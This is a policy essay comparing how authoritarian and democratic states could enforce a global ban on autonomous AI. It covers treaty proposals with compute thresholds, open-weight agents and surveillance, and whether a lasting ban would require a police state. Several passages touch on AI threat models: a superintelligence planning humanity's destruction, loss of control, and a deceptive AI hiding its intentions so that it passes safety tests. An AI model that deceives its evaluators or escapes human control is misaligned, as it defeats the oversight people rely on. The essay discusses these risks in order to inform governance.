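# Authoritarian states' enforcement advantage under a global ban on autonomous AI

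## What a ban on autonomous AI would require governments to police

A global ban on autonomous AI would outlaw systems that pursue goals without continuous human direction, while tools and narrow, single-purpose systems would stay legal. People who propose such limits mainly fear that humans will lose control of machines more capable than they are. Because a treaty has no police force, each government would have to find and stop violators on its own territory, and governments differ greatly in their means of doing so. China makes companies submit public AI services to a regulator before launch, filters the internet and watches its citizens closely. Democracies do less of all this, and their courts and voters limit how much more they could do. Authoritarian states might therefore have an enforcement advantage, meaning that they could reach a given level of enforcement faster than democracies,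 or with less political and legal resistance. Whether they would depends largely on what police and regulators had to look for.

### Autonomous AI and tool AI

An autonomous AI pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world without a person approving each step. For example, a company might tell a software agent to cut its cloud-computing bill, and the agent might inspect the servers, move data, switch machines off and cancel contracts without sign-off on each change. A tool AI answers or computes on request and leaves the decisions and actions to people, as when a program estimates the probability of a tumour from an X-ray and a radiologist decides what to do.

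The line between tools and agents is harder to police than these two cases suggest, because both can run on the same model. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a developer sets by training the model on data. A programmer can turn a question-answering model into an agent without changing its parameters, by adding software, known as scaffolding, that feeds the model's outputs back to it as new inputs and connects it to a web browser, a command line or a payment account.

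The physicist Anthony Aguirre tries to allow for this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by defining a system as strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots meet this definition, but OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 does not. Aguirre also concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people cannot easily make autonomous. Inspectors therefore could not rely on how a manufacturer labels its product.

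A government could ban building autonomous systems, running them, or doing research towards them, and its inspectors would have to look in different places for each. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and months of work in a building with a conspicuous electricity supply. Running a finished model takes far less. Anyone with enough hardware can copy an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and run it as an agent. Research may leave little physical trace beyond notes and small experiments. A ban only on building would probably be the easiest to enforce, but people could still run existing models as agents.

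### Aguirre's proposal

Aguirre's essay comes closest to a worked-out proposal that targets autonomy, but Aguirre does not want to forbid autonomy alone. Aguirre argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy with high generality (competence across many kinds of task) and high intelligence (performance at or above human expert level), and interprets AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a label for that combination.

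The rules get stricter as a system combines more of the three properties. Developers would not need permission to train a system that is strong in only one, though some uses might need approval before release. For a system strong in two, the developer would have to register the training with a national authority, submit to independent audits and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of major harm stays below a set level. For a system strong in all three, the authority would have to approve a safety plan before training began, and the finished system would need a kill switch that nobody could remove.

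Aguirre would prohibit outright only models that took more than 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train or that run at more than 10^20 FLOP per second, until governments agreed internationally to lift the cap. An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so the speed limit corresponds to about 100,000 of them running one system. Very few organisations could exceed it. Below the caps, Aguirre relies heavily on liability. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm without proof of fault, and executives could face personal and even criminal liability for gross negligence. The hope is that companies would then choose not to build full AGI until they could make it controllable.

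A flat ban on autonomous AI would go much further than Aguirre's proposal. His "Tool AI" includes competent agents as long as they are narrow and controllable, and self-driving cars would remain under existing road-safety rules. Governments enforcing a flat ban would have to police many small, weak systems that Aguirre leaves alone.

### The draft agreement of Scher and colleagues

The most fully drafted proposal similar to a ban on autonomous AI targets artificial superintelligence instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a model treaty, article by article, for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. They define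 artificial superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so inspectors cannot test its abilities in advance. Scher and colleagues therefore propose limits on measurable quantities, along with a legal presumption that unauthorised AI development exceeding those limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A prosecutor would need to prove how much computation took place, but not what the developer intended. The limits are expressed in FLOP and in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip.

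| Limit | Rule | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may train a new model with more computation than this | The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 |
| 10^23 FLOP | Nobody may use more than this for the further training of an existing model | One tenth of the limit for new models |
| 10^22 FLOP | Training above this needs a report in advance, written approval and monitoring | About a week's work for 16 H100 chips |
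| 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters may operate only in declared, monitored facilities | About $500,000 worth of chips in 2025 |

The limit on training is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's, and lower than the computation used to train 50 to 100 models that existed by mid-2025. The limit on cluster size supports it by slowing violations. Sixteen H100s at full capacity would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and, at that rate, about two years to reach 10^24. To stop people from splitting a large cluster into small ones, Scher and colleagues count chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, share very fast connections or work together on the same job.

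Each government would have 120 days to locate its large clusters, mainly by tracking chips through the supply chain and by inspection, and bring them into declared facilities. Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer's government would hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors on site would then have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an agreed list. The coalition's technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

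The draft would also have governments restrict research that makes frontier models more capable or that would undermine verification, the methods by which one party gains confidence that another is complying with the agreement. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but defend them because better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit. They use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, and governments would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues accept that a state could abuse such powers, but they judge the race to superintelligence to be a greater authoritarian danger.

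The draft leaves people mostly free to run models that already exist. Developers have published the parameters of many strong models, and Scher and colleagues regard it as infeasible to stop people from using them. They add that controls on running models would require more invasive measures than controls on training. Leaving out such controls is reasonable for their purpose, but a ban on autonomous AI that covered running models would need them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and adds agent software trains nothing, may need only one server, and stays below every limit in the table. The cluster and training limits could cover the building of new autonomous systems fairly well, but they offer little help against people who put existing models to a forbidden use, who would be the largest group for police to watch.

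### Who might break the ban

A violator could be an army or intelligence service that builds or runs forbidden systems in a secret facility. It could also be a known company with an address, employees, investors and data-centre contracts, or a small group or individual with an open-weight model and a few chips, owned or rented. Scher and colleagues worry most explicitly about secret state projects inside the coalition and about countries that stay outside it. They set their cluster limit above what ordinary people own so that hobbyists do not break the rules by accident.

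These violators have to be stopped in different ways. A regulator who suspects a known company can demand records, inspect the premises, impose fines or withdraw a licence, and the company has much to lose. Authorities first have to find a small group among the millions of people who own or rent computers. Domestic police are useless against a covert state programme because they answer to the government running it, so other governments, inspectors and whistleblowers have to detect it.

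Domestic enforcement means a government stops the people and firms on its territory from doing what the ban forbids, while state compliance means the government itself refrains, including in secret programmes. The first article of the Scher draft contains both duties, since a party may not "engage in or permit" activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. Aguirre makes the same distinction, observing that governments would have to stop corporations and also reach agreements "to stop themselves".

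Domestic enforcement and treaty compliance are easy to confuse. "China could enforce a ban" may mean that the Chinese government could shut down a disobedient company in Shanghai, or that it would keep its promise to the United States. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second, and some of the same facts may even support one and weaken the other. A government that faces no independent courts or free press can close a private laboratory quickly, and for the same reason can open a secret one with less fear of exposure at home. The enforcement advantage, as defined above, concerns only domestic enforcement, so a state could have a large one and still be a bad treaty partner.

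In this debate, an "authoritarian" state is one whose rulers cannot lose power through a competitive election and whose courts, press and legislature cannot reliably stop them. In a democratic state, voters can remove the government and independent courts can overrule it. China has a large, technically skilled bureaucracy, but many poorer dictatorships do not, and they may lack the staff or equipment to watch everybody even if they want to. Democracies differ in how far their constitutions protect speech and how much freedom they allow their police and intelligence services. Some countries hold real but unfair elections and fit neither category well. Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, so the comparison is often between those two.

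### The politics in late 2026

No such ban was in force at the start of December 2026. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies made commitments to slow the development of the most advanced models. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) gives experts' assessments of these commitments. A White House accord followed on 29 September. It provides for internal safety controls, an oversight team and external audits but does not legally compel the signatories to act, according to Mahmood's newspaper column *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (2026). Between governments, the main event was Xi Jinping's visit to Donald Trump in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's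 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Neither measure restricts what either country may build or run, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Before the two presidents' next meeting, planned for November in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the countries would go on competing over AI but had to work together to reduce its risks. The plans for the dialogue in Shenzhen included sharing methods of testing AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Mahmood wrote that month that American policymakers wanted to extend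 their country's lead by up to two years before negotiating an AI agreement with China.

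## The view that authoritarian states could enforce a ban more easily

The case for an enforcement advantage starts with individuals and small firms that run existing models as agents, who are the hardest violators to find. Its strongest form has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A ban on autonomous AI has to reach many small actors as well as a few large companies.
2. To reach them, a government must know who is running what, control the intermediaries they depend on, and be able to act quickly.
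3. Some authoritarian states can already do all of this.
4. Democracies would have to build the same abilities against legal and political resistance.
5. The same treaty would therefore cost the two kinds of state different amounts.

No author seems to have stated all five steps of the argument in one place. Samuel Hammond comes closest, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He describes draft Chinese rules that required user verification and security reviews for chatbots, and predicts that Western democracies are "unlikely to ever adopt such strict controls over AI". But Hammond is not discussing a treaty and does not want to stop AI development. A short forum post, *Is CCP authoritarianism good for building safe AI*, contrasts American companies, which work under a rule of "do it until we ban it", with Chinese companies, which know that the government might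 close them or jail their staff.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the best technical support for the claim about small actors. The claim about resistance comes from *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, an article in the newsletter From the New World. The article attacks an academic plan for regulating advanced models but concedes that the plan would work "if not stopped by legislators, voters, or courts". The account of what China can already do comes from writers on Chinese regulation, several of whom doubt that the country's controls work as well as outsiders assume.

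### Why a ban might have to reach small actors

Barnett points out that a frontier model that took 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips to train can run on just a few. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Like Scher and colleagues, Barnett doubts that governments could stop people from using such a model once thousands had downloaded it.

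A single person can create agent software. In November 2025 an Austrian developer, Peter Steinberger, uploaded OpenClaw to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Kaohoon International's *China Restricts OpenClaw AI Use in Government and State Firms*. The program clears email, books restaurants and checks in for flights for its user. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reported that companies and consumers across China were experimenting with it by March.

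In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond uses an analogy to explain why enforcing a ban would be intrusive. If everyone could buy cheap, ordinary-looking glasses that let the wearer see through walls and clothing, people could give up on privacy, line their walls with lead, or ban the glasses. A ban would require inspectors with the power to examine anybody's glasses, because nobody could identify the illegal pairs by sight. An AI agent running on a home computer is about as hard to spot.

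This argument assumes a ban on running autonomous systems. It would be much weaker under the Scher draft, which Barnett's own plan follows, because the police would mostly be looking for large clusters.

### How China could reach them

Suppose a small trading firm in Chengdu runs a forbidden agent. The police first have to connect the activity with a person. China requires people to prove their identity to get a phone number, an internet connection or an account for posting online, so an investigator who notices a suspicious account can quickly identify its holder. Registration is much less useful if nobody has noticed anything, because it records who holds an account but not what software the holder runs at home.

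Automated surveillance could help to pick out suspects, but better data would not remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, explains that officials who use a predictive system have to choose a threshold for raising the alarm. If they set it low, they punish many innocent people and provoke a backlash, and if they set it high, they miss real threats. The article says China swings between tightening and abrupt loosening for this reason. Police looking for illegal agents among hundreds of millions of internet users would face the same choice.

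A government can also enforce a ban through the companies that small users depend on, such as cloud firms, app stores and internet providers. China's filing system gives officials a list of the companies that offer AI to the public and the power to delay a launch. Officials could order those companies to refuse agent software or to report customers who run it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes Chinese regulation as "tightening oversight at entry points", which this strategy requires, but adds that the rules mainly target harmful content and security problems. Officials would have to adapt them to enforce a ban on autonomous AI.

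Chinese licensing does not reach foreign services, so the state filters traffic at the border. State-owned carriers run the international connections and drop traffic to blocked addresses, which could include foreign AI agent services and sites that host model parameters. *Viewpoint — Digital freedom* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2026) argues that this system, the Great Firewall, worked because controlling information used to mean controlling channels of distribution. Conversations with a chatbot are harder to control because they are private. A downloaded model is harder still to control because using it sends nothing across the border. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues more generally that even the most powerful security agency can no longer treat national borders as watertight.

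The Communist Party also has committees inside technology firms and research institutes. A party official in a laboratory could hear about a forbidden project long before a regulator did, and could pass down orders from the leadership. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how a proposed 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models would fare in China, suggests that using these committees for enforcement is an underexplored option. This would work only if the officials cared about AI safety, and the essay gives no example of a committee that has done this for AI.

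Once officials have found a violator, they can act fast because few people can stop them. A Chinese judge is unlikely to suspend an order from the central leadership, and no opposition party can campaign to repeal it. In 2020 regulators blocked the financial company Ant Group's share offering at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised China's financial regulation. In spring 2026 Chinese authorities blocked a foreign purchase of the AI agent company Manus and ordered the parties to unwind the deal, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The Manus case is weaker evidence of an authoritarian advantage, since American presidents can also block or reverse foreign acquisitions on national-security grounds.

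China's response to OpenClaw is probably the closest thing to a trial of these powers on autonomous AI. In March 2026, only four months after the program's release, government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing it on office devices. Some had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. But the notices covered the state's own workplaces, where the government was acting much as an employer does. The US Congress made a similar rule in 2022 when it barred TikTok from federal devices. Chinese officials were also divided. Kaohoon International reported that local governments in major technology and manufacturing regions had spent the previous month promoting OpenClaw. Because the government did not try to remove OpenClaw from private computers, the episode is poor evidence that it could.

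### Despotic and infrastructural power

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is "the capacity of the state to actually penetrate civil society" and carry out its decisions across its territory. A Chinese emperor had almost unlimited despotic power but little infrastructural power, so a subject who stayed out of sight was fairly safe.

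Mann treats the two as independent and derives four ideal types of state from them. The last column of the table below applies these types to a ban on autonomous AI.

| Type | Despotic power | Infrastructural power | Mann's examples | Against an illegal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feudal | Low | Low | Medieval European states | Rulers must bargain with local powers for any enforcement |
| Imperial | High | Low | Ancient Egypt, Persia, Rome | Rulers can punish anyone they find, but find few |
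| Bureaucratic | Low | High | Capitalist democracies | Officials can find many violators once the law lets them look |
| Authoritarian | High | High | Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, roughly | Officials can find many violators and punish them at once |

The argument fits China well because China today is near the authoritarian corner. Many poorer dictatorships are closer to the imperial type: their rulers can jail a programmer without trial but may never discover what the programmer is doing. In the Foundation for American Innovation essays, Hammond contrasts Afghanistan, where mountains and clan networks have kept the state weak, with Switzerland, which is highly decentralised and well governed. Afghanistan's government would probably find fewer illegal agents than Switzerland's, even if it were harsher.

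Poorer autocracies can buy some of the surveillance equipment they lack. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* describes how China exports such equipment through direct sales, technology partnerships and its Belt and Road investment programme. But buying cameras and software does not give a state the competent civil service it would need for inspection and record-keeping, which would make up most of the work of policing a ban.

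Rich autocracies may be able to enforce a ban but unwilling to do so. Zhang (2024), writing about China and the United Arab Emirates, observes that authoritarian countries have laws on data privacy and intellectual property but often enforce them laxly because of the national goal of promoting AI. In May 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued guidelines to regulate AI agents and encourage their development (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). The guidelines prioritize 19 areas of use, including energy, healthcare, the courts and banking (HKU, *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines*, 2026). A treaty would require Beijing to reverse this policy, which its ministries and local governments are now carrying out.

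Even in China, high despotic power does not guarantee that local officials carry out orders. *Local detours on a narrow path* attributes this to incentives. The central government makes the rules, but local officials do most of the enforcement and win promotion through growth, investment and prestige. During the air-pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. That changed only when the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed them. Officials in a city with a prized AI laboratory would have similar reasons to delay an inspection or make a safety report look better. The essay also cites an assessment of Chinese AI enforcement as "selective and uneven", with bursts of activity that follow the leadership's priorities. Such campaigns might suit an emergency shutdown better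 than a ban that must last for decades.

Mann saw a related weakness in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, which probably gave up some infrastructural reach in exchange for despotic power. Neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

### What democracies would have to add

Mann describes democracies as "despotically weak" but "infrastructurally strong". They tax income at source, hold much information about every resident, and can enforce a decision almost anywhere in the country within a day. Two of the abilities in the argument, knowing who runs what and controlling intermediaries, are mostly infrastructural, so a rich democracy would already have some capacity for both.

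Democracies also have surveillance technology. Slightly more democracies than autocracies had AI surveillance capabilities, according to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (2022). This count of countries does not measure how intensively each one watches people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traced six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China and found features that enable authoritarianism under both kinds of government. Systems under the direct control of the executive, especially in security and military institutions, often escaped formal oversight. Private companies hold much of the remaining information. Hammond argues that liberal countries have handed much invasive monitoring to employers, credit-scoring firms and data brokers.

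Democracies would therefore mainly have to authorise new uses of abilities they already have, so the premise that they would have to build these abilities is too strong. The resistance would be to that authorisation. China built real-name registration and the Great Firewall for political control. It has already paid for them, and its leaders could redirect them to enforcing a ban without winning a vote. An American government would need new legislation, and the constitution would limit what that legislation could allow.

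It would also need political support, which was missing in the autumn of 2026. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and thinks the public may oppose it too, as people come to depend on AI at work and at home.

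Public opinion could also reduce authoritarian states' advantage. Zhang cites a 2022 Ipsos survey in which China and Saudi Arabia were the most optimistic countries about AI. If voters in democracies are warier, some would welcome a ban and report violators. Chinese officials would not have to win an election after imposing a ban, but they would get less help from the public because they would be taking away something people like.

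Mann's essay also suggests that a democracy might have more trouble getting a ban past its biggest AI companies than punishing the small users it catches, whereas the argument expects resistance to come from the small users. Democratic states, he writes, are strong against individuals and weak groups but feeble against dominant ones. The large AI companies are the easiest violators to find, but they have lobbyists, which a hobbyist with an illegal agent does not.

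### Which premises can be tested

- **Small actors.** This is partly a technical question. Engineers can measure how much hardware a capable agent needs, and the amount falls as models become more efficient. Whether police have to care about small users depends on what the treaty forbids.
- **The abilities needed.** Past cases can show whether governments have suppressed cheap, widespread technologies without knowing who used them, and whether control of a few suppliers was enough.
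- **What authoritarian states can do now.** One can check how far China's filing system reaches beyond public services, and how well its earlier bans held once local officials had reasons to ignore them.
- **Resistance in democracies.** Statutes and court rulings settle much of the legal part. The political part is a forecast, and a serious accident involving an AI agent could change it within weeks.
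- **Unequal cost.** Researchers could compare the time and money that two governments spend to reach the same rate of detection. They could not settle by measurement how much a loss of privacy or due process should count as a cost, and for a democracy that may be the largest item.

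## The view that a lasting ban would need a police state

Some critics of AI bans think people would lose more privacy every year a ban lasted. As chips and algorithms improve, breaking the ban takes less money and equipment, so a government enforcing it has to watch more people. Authoritarian states' head start would then matter mainly in the early years. Eventually democracies would have to police their citizens as closely as autocracies do, or let the ban fail.

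### Why enforcement might get harder every year

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) gives the fullest version of this argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He considers a ban that holds back advanced AI for more than ten years and has no fixed end date. He put the chance that society would impose one at 10% to 50%.

He argues that countries would have an incentive to cheat on a ban. Governments have repeatedly failed to eliminate tax havens because a country can attract capital by undercutting others' tax rates. He thinks a country that developed advanced AI alone would gain far more, and might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He concludes that a lasting ban would need very strong global coordination, probably a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join.

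Violating the ban would also get cheaper over time. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made computer hardware eleven times as expensive to produce, three or four halvings, or about a decade, would cancel the increase. Algorithms may improve even faster. Matthew Barnett cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months, though the uncertainty is wide.

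He uses the human brain, which runs on about 12 watts, to show how far costs could fall. Using an estimate of the brain's computing power, he reckons that people could eventually train a human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which is what a brain performing 10^15 operations per second would do in about 30 years. That much computing cost around $1 million in 2023. Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training above the same amount. If he is right, a laboratory could in time build human-level AI without exceeding their limit.

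The brain proves only that efficient intelligence is physically possible. Nobody knows when researchers will find algorithms that match it, and a ban would slow the search. But Matthew Barnett doubts that governments could slow it enough, because people improve algorithms through small experiments and share the results online. Stopping them would take worldwide monitoring and a police force that suppressed what most people regard as free speech. He concludes that a ban could plausibly last more than a few decades only under "a global police state", but calls this uncertain because it depends on how well humanity can coordinate.

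Scher and colleagues accept much of this argument. They concede that if algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their restrictions on research are meant to avoid that situation by having governments monitor specialists instead of the general public.

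Few people now have the skills to do forbidden AI research, but over several decades others could learn them, and AI systems could do some of the work. Automating this research would usually require both unmonitored chips and the parameters of a capable enough model, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests tighter security at AI companies and limits on releasing parameters. Neither measure would affect models that are already public.

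If a ban also covered running autonomous AI, the police would have to deal with small actors from the start rather than decades later.

### Whether a ban would have to last that long

A government could avoid the worst of this by ending the ban early. Matthew Barnett is undecided about short pauses, but he expects governments to extend them. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close all its plants. He thinks an AI pause would go the same way if companies had to prove their systems safe, since nobody knows how to show that an AI isn't hiding its intentions. Computing power would also build up during the pause, so governments might hesitate to lift it for fear of a sudden jump in capabilities.

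However, his own examples include bans that did not last. Scientists adopted a voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA research in 1974 and soon lifted it, and the 2014 American moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, also ended. A treaty could state in advance what evidence would end an AI ban, though it might be hard to agree on a test that a deceptive system could not pass.

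Scher and colleagues cannot rely much on the ban ending early, because they want a treaty that can last for decades, though they think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially. One condition they suggest for lifting it is that researchers have had years of success at solving alignment problems, meaning problems in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has a more modest aim. It treats the spread of capabilities to smaller actors as likely, and recommends using the delay from controls on computing power to prepare for it. A ban with that aim could end before the police had to search homes, but only if the preparation succeeded.

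Some long de facto bans have also worked without a police state. Building a nuclear plant remained legal in the United States, but nuclear capacity has stayed almost flat since 1990, partly because regulators could keep adding requirements. Matthew Barnett uses this case to show how an indefinite AI ban might come about, but it also counts against his conclusion, because a licensing agency can hold back an industry for decades without spying on the public. The regulators' job was easier because nobody can hide a nuclear power station. Frontier AI training is also hard to hide for now, but an agent on a home computer is not.

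### How strict the policing would have to be

A government needs near-total surveillance to enforce a law only if a few undetected violations would be disastrous. Easy and widespread lawbreaking does not by itself force it to build a police state. States tolerate a good deal of tax evasion, for example, and still collect taxes.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines that situation in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited power to prevent crimes, no world body can reliably resolve the gravest disputes between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

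Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The threat of punishment would not deter everyone, and the few exceptions could destroy hundreds of cities. States would need what he calls preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and passes suspicious behaviour to human officers, who can send a drone or a police unit. If this cost $140 per person per year, covering everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP. Matthew Barnett quotes the passage to show what enforcing an AI ban might involve.

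Bostrom treats harms that build up from many small acts differently. No single car causes dangerous global warming, so a government can punish polluters afterwards and let a few escape. Forbidden AI could resemble either case. If one hidden system could slip out of human control and destroy civilisation, the police would have to stop every such system. If illegal agents mostly committed fraud or deleted the wrong files, catching most of the people running them would be enough. A flat ban on autonomous AI would cover both kinds of system, and policing them equally hard would make little sense.

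*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) finds that the spread of capable models is less visible to regulators and harder to police than large training runs, but considers this spread unlikely to produce the kind of world that Bostrom describes. If so, governments could tolerate some violations of a ban.

Matthew Barnett demands a lot of a ban because he judges it by whether it achieves what its supporters want. He would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he found the evidence too weak, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand ordinary human morality and act on it. GPT-4's behavior is limited evidence about autonomous AI, since people mostly used it to answer questions, and an agent has many more opportunities to do harm.

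Bostrom argues that the possibility of such technologies is a reason to strengthen surveillance, but he does not advocate the freedom tag. Nor does he say whether that reason outweighs the dangers, which include helping despots to survive. His case covers only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, which do not include using an AI agent to book a restaurant. He also suggests starting with narrower measures, such as screening laboratory staff, or having a few monitored firms supply synthetic DNA so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine.

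Bostrom warns that a surveillance system might take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. A state could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, but Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that a later government might use it to impose totalitarian rule. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use would reduce the risk, though he leaves open whether this safeguard would work in practice.

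### What would happen to democracies

Bostrom considers a biological technology that would let one person kill billions. He writes that a state that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy would be a "delinquent" member of the international community, comparable to a failed state that shelters terrorists. If an AI ban had similar stakes, other countries would press democracies to give up the legal protections that now make enforcement harder for them, because one country's failure could endanger everyone. China would also have to expand its monitoring, because its real-name registration does not reveal what software people run at home.

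Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the same 2023 debate as Matthew Barnett, regards this as a decisive objection. Belrose doubts that governments could agree on a worldwide pause, but argues that if they did, the system needed to enforce it would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Belrose refers readers to Barnett for the supporting argument, so their views are not independent evidence.

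The tyranny might be permanent because a world government would have no rivals. Bostrom points out that if a harmful ideology captured such a government, no other country could show that a different system worked better. Matthew Barnett adds that the damage could outlast the ban, noting that people in eastern Germany still vote differently from those in the west decades after reunification. East Germany's police state collapsed after about 40 years, but it had a richer and freer Germany next door, and a global regime would have no such neighbour.

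The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see a danger to democracy even without a world government. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they oppose non-proliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences for building models and bans on open-weight models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread, that criminals can ignore licences, and that monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. Governments would therefore need "increasingly draconian measures", they argue.

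*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that a government serious about non-proliferation would have to restrict open-weight models, control access to capable models over the internet, and decide which models companies could release. Nuclear non-proliferation could rely on the difficulty of making enriched uranium, but the paper argues that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. It also predicts that other powerful digital technologies will follow, so each extension of state power would become a precedent for the next. It describes existing export controls on chips as a modest step, and argues that anyone who wants more should say where they would stop.

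*AI as Normal Technology* also objects on principle, arguing that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It considers catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk. This objection would trouble a democracy much more than an autocracy, whose rulers can impose a ban without persuading anybody that the danger is real. If an accident settled the dispute, much of this objection would no longer apply.

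Part of their argument applies less well to a true ban. They warn that non-proliferation concentrates AI in a few companies and makes everyone depend on the same models, but under a ban no company could lawfully have the forbidden systems. They propose building resilience instead, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example by patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Scher and colleagues support such work but think it insufficient, because some attacks may be cheap to carry out and almost impossible to defend against.

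Voters might also drop the ban long before they accepted cameras around their necks. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a case that supports this, in which the American government imposed export controls on encryption software, proposed giving itself access to private communications, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually rolled back the restrictions.

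Under this reply, democracy survives because the ban fails. Matthew Barnett anticipates the reply and thinks people should view an indefinite ban less favorably whether the police state is impossible or merely terrible. The ban would probably also fail unevenly, since autocracies have no voters who can force a repeal.

Voters in democracies also might not get a clear choice about surveillance, which can grow through small steps that few people notice. The policy analyst Dean Ball explained to the writer Yascha Mounk that the American government generally needs a warrant to tap a citizen's phone, but it can buy sensitive data from commercial vendors, and national-security law does not count analysing that data as surveillance. After a disaster, voters might demand the surveillance themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan note that Americans accepted wider FBI surveillance after terrorists began using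 dynamite.

### Whether having no ban would be worse for freedom

Scher and colleagues call the race to superintelligence the greater authoritarian danger because of who would control the result. On the current path, a private company would probably build the first superintelligence with little public oversight. If the system did what its owners wanted, perhaps one to ten people would control it, and they might gain economic and military power that nobody could challenge. A ban would give societies time to set up institutions that could prevent this.

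This scenario requires a superintelligence that obeys its owners. Scher and colleagues do not think developers are on track to build one, and they mainly fear a system that nobody controls. The default path could still be worse than a ban, because human extinction is worse than dictatorship, but then the case for the ban rests mostly on the risk of extinction. Someone who considers both outcomes far-fetched, as Narayanan and Kapoor largely do, has little reason to accept new surveillance to avoid them.

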